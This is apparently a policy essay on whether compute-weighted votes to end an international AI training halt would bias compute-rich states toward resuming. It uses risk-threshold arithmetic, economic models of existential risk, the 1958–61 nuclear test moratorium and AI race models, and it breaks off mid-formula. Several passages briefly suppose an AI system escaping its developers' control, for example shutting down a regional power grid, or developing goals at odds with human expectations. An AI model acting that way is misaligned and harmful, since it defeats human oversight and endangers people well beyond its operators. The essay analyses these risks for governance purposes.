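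The freeze is worth 60 to the leader only if it reliably stops the runner-up from training. If the leader suspects that the runner-up is training in secret, the freeze is worth less, and its value falls further with every month of suspicion. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. A halt policed mainly by counting chips and inspecting buildings would require less of China than one that depended on access to weights, but it would not reduce American reluctance.

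The chances of winning are also hard to judge because they depend on the measure used. The United States has far more AI compute than China. Yet in July 2026 Bessent put the American lead in AI at only about a year, according to 赵, and 周 argues that the gap between the two countries' best models is narrowing. 周's main example is Kimi K3, a Chinese model that ranked fourth overall among 189 models in an independent test that month. A government would feel confident about a restart if it looked at chips, but might prefer to keep the halt and preserve its lead if it looked at models.

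The best argument that compute-rich states would gain the most from resuming is that automated AI research could make the number of chips matter more. This argument is much stronger than the one from idle hardware. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes how years of progress might fit into months once AI systems do most of the research, because developers can copy them and run the copies in parallel. Since the copies need chips, the country with the most compute in such a race would also have the most researchers, and a lead of a few months at the restart could become very large. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

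A halt may itself change countries' relative positions if it forbids training but lets companies keep building data centres. A country whose share of compute was rising could wait and restart from a better position, while its rival would want to resume sooner. Bessent's forecast of an 80 per cent American share in 2028 would favour waiting. But IANS reported that he put the 2025 share at 50 per cent in Dallas, and its *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026) reported that he had put it at about 60 per cent a week earlier. Epoch AI's figures for the American share are already above 70 per cent, and a rise from there to 80 per cent would improve the American position only modestly.

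*Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a strategy for this sort of uncertainty from RAND, an American research organisation. The United States would pay to preserve its ability to secure an advantage and would also build technology to verify possible agreements. A government following that advice could accept a halt for some time, provided that it could still withdraw. It would also keep the military uses of AI that it already has. 周 cites foreign press reports that American forces have used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran, and a halt on training would leave such systems in service.

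President Trump has shown little interest in a freeze. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down or be regulated, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins." But the question concerned a slowdown by the industry, with no promise that China would stop too, so his answer is weaker evidence of how he would view a freeze that also bound China. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that two months later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

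### States with few chips

States without chips also have a stake in whether a halt ends, so they are not a neutral check on the states that have them. Many want AI's benefits badly, and some may want those benefits sooner than the United States does, because a country with too few doctors or teachers has more to gain from a cheap and capable substitute than a country with plenty of both.

They also fear exclusion. Wilkinson and colleagues find that many governments in the Global South put access to computing power, data and infrastructure ahead of writing their own rules. They also find that anxiety about access has made middle powers, countries such as Britain that are rich but well behind the two leaders, less willing to support strict governance. 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large AI models, 86 per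 cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the venture capital. A government outside that group could see a halt as an agreement among the rich to keep what they have.

It is much less clear that resuming would help countries that are behind. The same few countries would build the next models and take most of the profits. Under a halt, existing models would continue to spread, and they would become cheaper as chips moved from training to serving users. Countries that are behind would also have time to build data centres. Europe could use that time, since Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy calculate that all of its major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single cluster in Indiana. A government should prefer the halt if it cares most about the size of the gap, and should prefer to resume if it cares most about what the best AI can do for its citizens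 and believes they will be able to afford it.

Middle powers with their own AI companies would both gain and lose from a halt. Liz Kendall, a British minister, told London Tech Week in June 2026 that Britain had to gain more sovereign control over AI because so few companies controlled the compute. *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* proposes remedies that include support for British work on AI hardware and new kinds of foundation model. A halt would stop American companies from getting further ahead, but it would also forbid a British company from training a model large enough to catch up. Taiwan and the Netherlands have a clearer interest in voting to resume, since TSMC and ASML would lose orders if nobody needed larger clusters.

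Some states may care less about either result than about what they could get for their vote. A government whose few votes would bring the United States up to the quota might refuse until it received chips, cheap access to new models or something unrelated to AI. Large powers already offer similar help. In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and AI cooperation centres for six regional groupings that include ASEAN and the African Union, according to 新华社's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026). Those offers were not tied to a vote on resumption, but similar ones easily could be.

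A state that withholds its vote until it is paid delays resumption even if training has become safe, and once paid, it votes yes even if training is still dangerous. Weighting votes by compute limits vote-selling because most poor countries would have almost no voting power to sell. Buyers would focus on the few states with medium-sized compute holdings whose votes could complete a majority.

### What governments say they want

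No major government has asked for a halt, so we can only infer their views on ending one. Bessent's statements come closest to a declaration of interest. He has called compute a contest that the United States must not lose, and he forecasts that by 2028 it will have an 80 per cent share, with 15 per cent for China and 5 per cent for everyone else. In October he criticised "alarmism" about AI but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). If an official with these views cast the American vote, other governments would have good reason to ask how much the safety evidence had influenced a yes vote.

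The clearest Chinese warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, where 青原 wrote that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and might even threaten human survival. Policymakers in Beijing had also been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers were raising, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But 青原 also attacks unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, asks for computing power for the Global South, and wants room for industry to experiment. 青原 doesn't call for slower development, and jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy.

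That combination makes sense for a country in second place. China would benefit much more from rules that made the leader's systems safer than from rules that preserved the present ranking. If a halt came with relief from export controls, China might accept a long one while its companies caught up in chips. Without that relief, each year of a halt could leave China further behind in hardware and give it more reason to press for an early restart.

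Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the strongest statement on human control. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, none of them a halt, that Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. They cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

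Britain has an interest here too. It has few chips but a well-regarded AI Security Institute, whose expertise Burnham offered to other countries in the same remarks. Britain would have more influence if a decision to resume depended on independent tests than if it depended on how many chips each country had. Burnham would therefore not be a disinterested judge of which voting rule was best, though that is no reason to distrust him on the danger.

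All these statements are imperfect guides to a future vote. Bessent was partly talking up the American economy, 青原 was writing for a party journal, and Burnham was facing questions from members of Parliament. Officials may also see their advantages differently after several years of a halt than they do in 2026, with training unrestricted.

### Whose gain counts as the state's?

A state votes as a block, but its citizens disagree about AI. In a poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said too quickly. About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence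 is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which makes the respondents' order of priorities close to the reverse of Bessent's.

Some opposition is also local and practical. ChinaTechNews reports that US state lawmakers are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Pennsylvania requires developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on matters such as energy prices and the environment. Superville and Tang describe politicians of both parties backing away from data centres in an election year while Trump continued to support them. The United States has more compute than any other country, but these opponents do not feel that its chips are making them richer.

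Public opinion could therefore make a compute-rich government more likely to favour keeping a halt. The poll can't show how strong this effect would be, because its questions were about the pace of AI and not about ending a halt.

Opinion could also shift after a few quiet years without new models. Nothing in a compute-weighted vote would make the result reflect how opinion is divided. The few companies that own the chips know exactly what they stand to gain and can afford to press their case, while the many people who would rather wait have other things to worry about.

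### When the conflict points towards resumption

Early in a halt, a compute-rich government has fairly weak selfish reasons to end it. Its companies can still sell access to existing models, its lead is safe if the halt holds, and in the United States most voters would like AI to slow down. The reasons to end the halt get stronger as the chips age and revenue stops growing. This happens faster if the government suspects a rival of cheating, because the halt then no longer protects its lead. Owning shares in the AI companies would give the government another reason to end the halt.

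Whether the leading state would rather end a halt or keep it depends most on whether it expects to win the race that would follow. A state confident of winning sees the halt as an obstacle, while one that fears being overtaken can share the world's interest in waiting, even if its only motive is to stay ahead.

Weighting votes by compute makes the conflict of interest worse, because a state with more chips has more votes as well as more confidence that it would win an AI race. Under a quota of three-quarters, the United States could not lift the halt alone with 46 per cent of the world's compute. It could with 80 per cent, and it would also be surer of winning. The rule would give a state the power to end the halt at about the point where it had the most to gain from doing so.

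## How much more risk would a state accept if it had more to gain?

A state with more to gain from resuming AI training would accept a higher risk of catastrophe, unless it would also lose proportionally more in a catastrophe. A short calculation shows how much more risk it would accept, and how far that level can differ from the one that would be best for the world.

### The risk threshold

Suppose a state gains *G* if training resumes and goes well, and loses *L* if it ends in catastrophe. Both amounts are changes from what the state would have if the halt continued, in a common unit such as money or years of healthy life. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the state can expect to gain (1 − *p*)*G* and to lose *pL*. It votes yes when

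(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, which is the same as *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the state's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still vote to resume. Dividing the top and bottom by *G* gives 1/(1 + *L*/*G*), so the threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. A state that would lose four times what it could gain has a threshold of one in five, whatever its size. A larger possible gain doesn't raise the threshold if the possible loss grows in proportion.

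The world also has a threshold, which comes from adding up everyone's gains and losses. Resuming is premature when *p* is above that threshold. The gap between the world's threshold and that of the state with the deciding votes therefore measures how much the conflict of interest matters.

### An example with three blocs

Suppose State A has 75 per cent of the votes and State B has 15 per cent, roughly the American and Chinese shares of large chip clusters in May 2025. The remaining states share the other 10 per cent. The gains and losses in the table are invented.

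| | Votes | Gain *G* | Loss *L* | Loss per unit of gain | Risk threshold | Expected result if *p* is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 75% | 60 | 240 | 4 | 20% | +15 |
| State B | 15% | 15 | 135 | 9 | 10% | −7.5 |
| Other states | 10% | 25 | 600 | 24 | 4% | −68.75 |
| World | 100% | 100 | 975 | 9.75 | 9.3% | −61.25 |

At a risk of 15 per cent, State A expects to gain 51 and lose 36, so it votes yes. Its votes are enough to pass the proposal under any quota up to three-quarters. Everyone else expects to be worse off by about five units for each unit State A gains. The 15 per cent is an illustration, although *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between two countries, uses the same number as its estimate of the tail risk.

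State A would resume too early at any risk between 9.3 and 20 per cent. Its vote does the most damage near the top of that range, where it has almost nothing to gain by resuming. At a risk of 19.9 per cent, State A's expected gain is 0.3 units and the world's expected loss is 114 units.

When the risk is below 9.3 per cent, State A's vote to resume is right for the world, even though the other states would vote no above 4 per cent. At a risk of 6 per cent, for example, the world would expect to gain 35.5 units from resuming, but the other states would reject it if they had the deciding votes. They also have a conflict of interest, which leads to needless delay.

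The example also shows that safety research can backfire if it makes training safe enough to benefit the state that controls the vote but not everyone else. Suppose the risk starts at 25 per cent. State A votes no, because it would expect to lose 15 units, and the halt continues. If research then lowers the risk to 15 per cent, State A changes its vote and the world's expected loss rises from zero to 61 units. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* makes a similar point: selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

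### What a larger gain does

If State A's gain changes and everything else stays the same, both thresholds move, because State A's gain is also part of the world's.

| State A's gain | State A's threshold | World's threshold | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.1% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 60 | 20.0% | 9.3% | 10.7 |
| 120 | 33.3% | 14.1% | 19.2 |
| 240 | 50.0% | 22.3% | 27.7 |

Doubling the gain from 60 to 120 raises the risk that State A would accept by 13 points. About five of those points are legitimate, because the world should also accept more risk when there is more to gain, and the rest are bias. A government that defends a yes vote by citing AI's enormous benefits may therefore be partly right, and the useful reply is to ask how much of the benefit would reach anyone else.

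The bias disappears when State A's threshold equals the world's. Write *G*ₐ and *L*ₐ for State A's gain and loss, and *G*ᵣ and *L*ᵣ for those of all the rest. The two thresholds are equal when

*L*ₐ/*G*ₐ = (*L*ₐ + *L*ᵣ)/(*G*ₐ + *G*ᵣ), which simplifies to *L*ₐ/*G*ₐ = *L*ᵣ/*G*ᵣ.

State A's loss per unit of gain must therefore match everyone else's. The rest of the world would lose 735 and gain 40, a ratio of 18.4. State A would gain 60, so its loss would need to be about 1,100 instead of 240.

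State A's loss would have to rise to 1,100 before its threshold matched the world's, at 5.2 per cent. A loss of 585 would lower State A's threshold to 9.3 per cent, which is the world's threshold in the table. But the world's losses include State A's, so the world's threshold would also fall, to 7 per cent.

For the counterargument about compute-rich states to hold, their losses from a catastrophe would have to exceed other states' losses by the same factor as their gains do. In the example, State A would lose more than State B but is still the most willing to gamble, because its loss is not larger by that factor. The next section discusses whether having the power to do the most harm brings a loss that large.

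### The option of waiting a year

The calculation so far treats the vote as a choice between now and never, but a state that votes no can vote again. Suppose a year of safety research lowers the risk from *p* to *p*′ and the wait takes *c* off the gain. The state compares *G* − *p*(*G* + *L*), its expected result from resuming now, with (1 − *p*′)(*G* − *c*) − *p*′*L*, its expected result from resuming in a year. It waits when

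(*p* − *p*′)(*G* + *L*) > (1 − *p*′)*c*.

The left side is the value of the extra safety, and the right side is what the state loses from the delay, which it loses only if things go well. If *c* is a fixed fraction of *G*, a state with twice the risk threshold needs about twice as large a fall in risk to justify a year's delay. State A's ratio of loss to gain therefore makes it less willing to wait as well as more willing to accept risk.

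Even so, State A would behave much better than its 20 per cent threshold suggests. Suppose the risk starts at 15 per cent and falls by a quarter each year, and each year of waiting reduces every bloc's gain by a tenth of its original size.

| Years of waiting | Risk at resumption | State A's expected result | World's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | +15.0 | −61.3 |
| 1 | 11.3% | +20.9 | −29.8 |
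| 2 | 8.4% | +23.7 | −9.0 |
| 3 | 6.3% | **+24.2** | +3.9 |
| 4 | 4.7% | +22.9 | +10.9 |
| 5 | 3.6% | +20.4 | **+13.5** |
| 6 | 2.7% | +17.0 | +12.9 |

State A would choose to wait three years, while the world would be best off waiting five. Resuming after three years is still premature, but the world loses about 10 units instead of 61.

That result depends on how fast the risk falls, and a compute-weighted vote is most dangerous when safety research has stalled. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Its main scenario, based on forecasters' judgements, assumes that a developer devoting all its computing power to safety would halve the risk every 2.9 months. At that rate, a 15 per cent risk would fall to about 1 per cent in a year, and State A and the world would both want to resume then.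 If research made no progress, State A would resume immediately, because waiting would only cost it money, while the world would be better off never resuming.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from the standpoint of people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs the risk of a launch against the deaths from disease and old age that a delay would allow. When the initial risk is low, launching as soon as possible is usually best. Otherwise, a delay of a few years is typically best, though very slow safety progress favours launching sooner because waiting reduces the risk so little.

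How much a state loses by waiting matters as much as the pace of research. If State A lost 10 units a year instead of 6, perhaps because its chips were ageing, it would resume after one year, at a risk of 11.3 per cent, and the world's expected loss would be 33 units. The yearly loss may also grow during a halt. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that as computing power grows, a rival that cheats needs less and less time to catch up.

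### What Charles Jones's models add

We can't tell from invented numbers which thresholds are realistic. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth, using standard assumptions about how people value money and life.

In the simpler of two models, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. Society chooses how many years to use AI, and should stop when a year of life is worth more years of consumption than the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, and once it reaches ten, further growth is no longer worth the danger.

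How long society should use AI depends on risk aversion (γ), which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and society should use AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high. The total risk of extinction is then one in three. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, however much consumption grows, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio falls to 5, which is already below 6, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up".

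In the second model, society takes the risk only once. Jones calculates that the gamble is worthwhile if the risk is below 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁, where *U*₀ is well-being without AI and *U*₁ is well-being if AI succeeds. This is the same risk threshold as before, where *L* is the *U*₀ that society would lose through extinction and *G* is the *U*₁ − *U*₀ that it would gain from success. The model assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

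| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7 per cent, so prosperity could not account for State A's 20 per cent threshold. Longer lives would justify a 20 per cent risk, as would a catastrophe smaller than extinction or a gain that Jones leaves out, such as power over rivals. A medical gain such as a cure for cancer would do little to divide countries in a vote, because they could all eventually use it and their thresholds would all rise. Power over rivals would divide them, because it would raise one state's threshold and lower its rivals'.

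Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious than Jones. Assuming what they consider realistic risk aversion, they conclude that a benevolent planner might prefer not to develop AI that could replace all human labour if the risk of extinction could not fall to zero. In their model, large risks are acceptable only if well-being has no ceiling.

#### Rich states and poor ones

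One of Jones's results counts against the three-bloc example. Life is worth more, measured in consumption, to people who consume more, so the rich should accept less risk than the poor. *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an interview from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports Jones's view that wealthy countries like the United States may not be the most willing to take the risk, since an extra thousand dollars matters more to someone who is poor.

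The simpler model gives an idea of the difference. When γ is 2, Jones's formula for the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to the American average. The formula gives 6 for Americans and 2.5 for a country with half their consumption. With growth of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 2 per cent, Americans should refuse to start, while the poorer country should continue until its consumption had risen by 71 per cent.

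This holds only if the growth reaches the poorer country. The other states in the example have a 4 per cent threshold because they get a quarter of the gains and bear more than three-fifths of the losses. If their gain rose from 25 to 150, their threshold would equal State A's. If compute-rich states credibly promised to share the proceeds of AI, other governments might therefore join them in voting yes. Whether that vote was premature would still depend on the risk.

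Jones also suspects that the entrepreneurs who build AI tolerate more risk than the average person. If they influence a compute-rich government, its vote may reflect a lower γ than its citizens have. In the table, lowering γ from 2 to about 1 raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 35 per cent, a bigger change than any increase in wealth could make.

#### The price of a delay

American regulators usually value a life at about $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, observes that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction within ten years that spending could halve, and finds that Americans should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing it. The average over ten million simulations with different assumptions is 8.1 per cent.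 In a third of them the right amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or the spending doesn't work.

This calculation puts no value on future generations or on anyone outside the group that pays. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary government cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

The same arithmetic applies to a halt. The biggest technology companies are spending 2 per cent of US GDP on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly $1,700 for each American. At $10 million a life, $1,700 is a fair price for lowering a person's risk of death by 0.017 percentage points, or one in 5,900. A year's delay that wasted the whole investment would still be worthwhile for Americans if it lowered each person's risk by at least that much.

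So if a government values its citizens' lives as highly as its regulators do, the cost of idle chips is a poor explanation for a premature vote to resume training. The government would need a larger motive, such as decades of faster growth or an advantage over a rival. Or it might give chip owners' losses more weight than a small change in everyone's chance of dying. This last possibility seems the most ordinary, but Jones's model can't capture it because the model has a single representative citizen.

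### Misjudging the risk

Every state in the model knows the true value of *p*. State A votes yes at 15 per cent because it considers the risk worth taking, and better evidence would not change its vote. Outside the model, a state could also vote yes because it has convinced itself that the risk is lower than it is.

Suppose State A's officials estimate the risk at half its true level. They will vote yes if they believe it is below 20 per cent, so they will vote yes whenever the true risk is below 40 per cent. At a true risk of 30 per cent, the expected loss is 30 units for their own country and 222.5 for the world. Unlike a state with biased preferences, which harms others for its own benefit, a state with biased beliefs can also harm itself.

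Matching State A's losses to its gains would not fix this. With a loss of 1,100, its threshold would equal the world's, at 5.2 per cent. Officials who estimated the risk at half its true level would still resume training at a true risk of up to 10.3 per cent.

Psychologists and economists have studied this sort of bias mostly in disputes about money. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues, pairs of people bargained over a legal settlement. Pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the case reached agreement less often than pairs who learned it afterwards. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes this to people evaluating the information selectively. It also reports evidence of the same bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, so experience and real stakes don't seem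 to remove it. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that in bargaining experiments with costly strikes, the strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome were more biased.

The effect may be smaller than those studies suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the settlement experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role first again agreed less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and the statistical analysis shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success, partly because the self-serving weight participants gave to legal arguments accounted for all of the difference.

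None of these experiments asked participants to estimate the probability of a disaster, and judgements of fairness leave more room for wishful thinking than judgements of probability. But officials deciding whether AI is safe would have to weigh conflicting expert arguments, much like what the participants did. The officials would also know which side they were on before reading those arguments.

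A modest bias in officials' risk estimates would matter less than State A's stakes. If officials estimated the risk at 90 per cent of its true level, State A would resume training at true risks of up to 22.2 per cent instead of 20. Bias alone would raise a state's threshold from the world's 9.3 per cent to 20 only if its officials underestimated the risk by more than half. That is a large error for officials who see the same test results as everyone else, though perhaps not if they choose which tests to run.

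The remedies differ too. Babcock and Loewenstein report that experimenters can reduce impasses by correcting bargainers' biases, and independent evidence or an outside review might similarly help a government that has misjudged the risk. Neither would help with a government that judged the risk correctly and found it acceptable.

### Disputed numbers and whose losses count

Nobody knows *p*. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites in the work on spending, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similarly bad was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The world's threshold in the example falls between those two answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions were asked from the perspective of people already worried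 about extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites an estimate of less than 1 per cent from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, and at that level of risk every bloc in the example should vote yes today.

The gains are just as uncertain. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large benefits will be delayed because growth will speed up only after AI has automated most of the tasks that hold production back. The paper also argues that a single weak link may be enough for someone to do great damage. The delay would therefore lower *G* in the early years without lowering *L*.

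Bostrom's estimate of *G* is far higher. Successful superintelligence might extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, so people alive today could gain 1,360 years and risk losing 40. The threshold for acceptable risk is then 1,360/1,400, or 97 per cent. With a gain of only 20 years, it would be 33 per cent. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the support for faster AI development in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. A government could accurately cite Bostrom to justify resuming training or Jones to justify waiting, depending on which it wanted.

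Adding up gains and losses across states is also a moral choice. The example counts a unit of loss in a poor country as equal to a unit in State A. If losses were instead measured in money, by what each country's people could pay to avoid them, poorer states' losses would count for less. If the other states' loss counted as 150 units instead of 600, the world's threshold would rise from 9.3 to 16 per cent, and at a risk of 15 per cent the world would expect to gain 6 units. The same vote would no longer be premature, even though its consequences for each person had not changed. Few people would accept that reasoning if it were stated plainly, but it can enter a cost-benefit analysis unnoticed.

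People not yet born have no votes under any rule, and the example leaves them out. If they would lose another 1,000 units in a catastrophe and gain nothing from an early resumption, the world's threshold would fall to 4.8 per cent. But they might gain a great deal. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones gives the future more weight in the case where AI makes consumption infinite and γ is 2. The acceptable risk drops from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent if AI halves it, because many more people would enjoy the longer lives.

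## Does the power to do the most harm make a state more careful?

A state with enough chips to train a dangerous AI system has reasons for caution that other states lack, but most of them weaken if the danger is global or a rival is close behind. A defender of compute-weighted votes can argue that compute-rich states would host an accident and be blamed for it, that they have the most wealth and power to lose, that their lead lets them wait, and that they know the most about the systems. These claims are separate, and some can be true when others are false. A government might know a great deal about AI and still bear little of the harm from a catastrophe, or it might stand to lose everything and still be too afraid of a rival to wait.

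### Causing harm and bearing it

The ability to cause harm makes a government careful only if it expects to suffer the harm itself, and whether it does depends on the size of the accident. If an AI system escaped its developers' control in Virginia and shut down the regional power grid, Americans would suffer nearly all of the harm and would know whom to blame. A government that expected 60 per cent of the world's gain from resuming training, but 90 per cent of the loss from accidents like this one, would be more cautious than the rest of the world needed it to be.

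In a catastrophe that killed everyone, by contrast, the United States would suffer about 4 per cent of the deaths, because it has about 4 per cent of the world's people. In the example with three blocs, State A was biased because it bore only a quarter of the loss for three-fifths of the gain. If every life counts equally, a country like the United States would bear an even smaller share of the loss.

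Owning the chips gives a state no extra reason to fear extinction. Its government would lose everyone it governs, but so would every other government, and most of the others would gain less by taking the risk.

A defender could answer that small accidents and large ones have the same causes. If a government makes developers isolate and monitor their systems to protect its own power grid, it also makes a global disaster less likely. This is a good reason to expect a compute-rich state to take some care when training AI after a restart. But the vote concerns the risk that remains after those precautions, and most of that risk falls on people in other countries.

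The prospect of blame does most to make a state careful about mid-sized disasters, which hurt other countries but leave their governments able to respond. Even then, a state with most of the world's AI compute would be hard to punish. Its leaders could also expect voters to blame them for letting a rival get ahead, whereas an extreme AI disaster might leave no voters alive to blame them.

An accident may not happen in a state that voted to resume training. Lifting the halt would allow training everywhere, including in states that voted no. If votes were assigned by ownership of compute, the United States would hold the votes for an American company's data centre in Malaysia, even though an accident at that data centre would happen in Malaysia.

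### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

Nuclear testing offers a partial check on these claims, because the states that could do the most harm also exploded weapons on their own territory. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the United States and the Soviet Union suspended tests from November 1958 to September 1961 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Britain, the third party to the talks, stopped too. The pause was informal, so any of the three could end it without asking the others.

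The negotiators disagreed about inspections. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would discover how much they had exaggerated their number of deliverable weapons. Burr and Montford (2003) recount in a briefing for the National Security Archive that advocates of low-yield battlefield weapons pressed Eisenhower and Kennedy to let them test. They conclude that pressure on both sides to test ended the moratorium.

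The Soviet Union was the first to resume nuclear testing. On 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, it exploded a 150-kiloton device in the atmosphere, and the United States responded with an underground test two weeks later, according to EBSCO. In October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb. Kennedy had promised not to resume atmospheric testing, but the United States resumed it in April 1962.

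Bowdoin College (2023) describes the fallout of 1961 and 1962 as the worst in history. Some of it fell on people near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. So the harm did occur inside the Soviet Union, but most of it fell on people who had no say in the decision to test. The United States had done something similar in 1954, when fallout from a 15-megaton test reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

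Blame eventually had an effect. Public concern about fallout forced new negotiations, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made them more urgent. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space. It still allowed underground tests, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016). France and China refused to join.

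The nuclear powers therefore gave up the kind of testing that spread fallout around the world and kept a kind that let them go on improving their weapons. They also acted after two years of heavy fallout, and governments would have no such chance to learn from a restart of AI training that went badly enough. The comparison may be a little unfair to these governments, though, because no single nuclear test threatened to destroy the state that carried it out. A government that believed a training run could destroy its own state would have a stronger reason to hold back than Kennedy or Khrushchev had.

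### When having more to lose leads to a gamble

A powerful state could lose its position through a catastrophe, which is a reason to keep a halt, or through defeat by a rival, which may be a reason to end the halt.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example in which the second fear outweighs the first. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control of it. If it holds off, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it regards a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control. A state that puts its own survival first will therefore build, even with a 10 per cent chance of losing everything.

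A well-policed halt would lower the 20 per cent chance of a secret Chinese project. If inspectors convinced Washington that the chance was below 10 per cent, then by the same reasoning Washington should wait. A vote to resume would let China train openly, so it would make sense for Washington only if it expected to stay ahead in the race that followed.

#### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

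A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams have nearly equal ability and the one that skimps most on safety wins.

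Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own safety alone. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. If one team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so every team chooses

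*s* = μ/(*en*),

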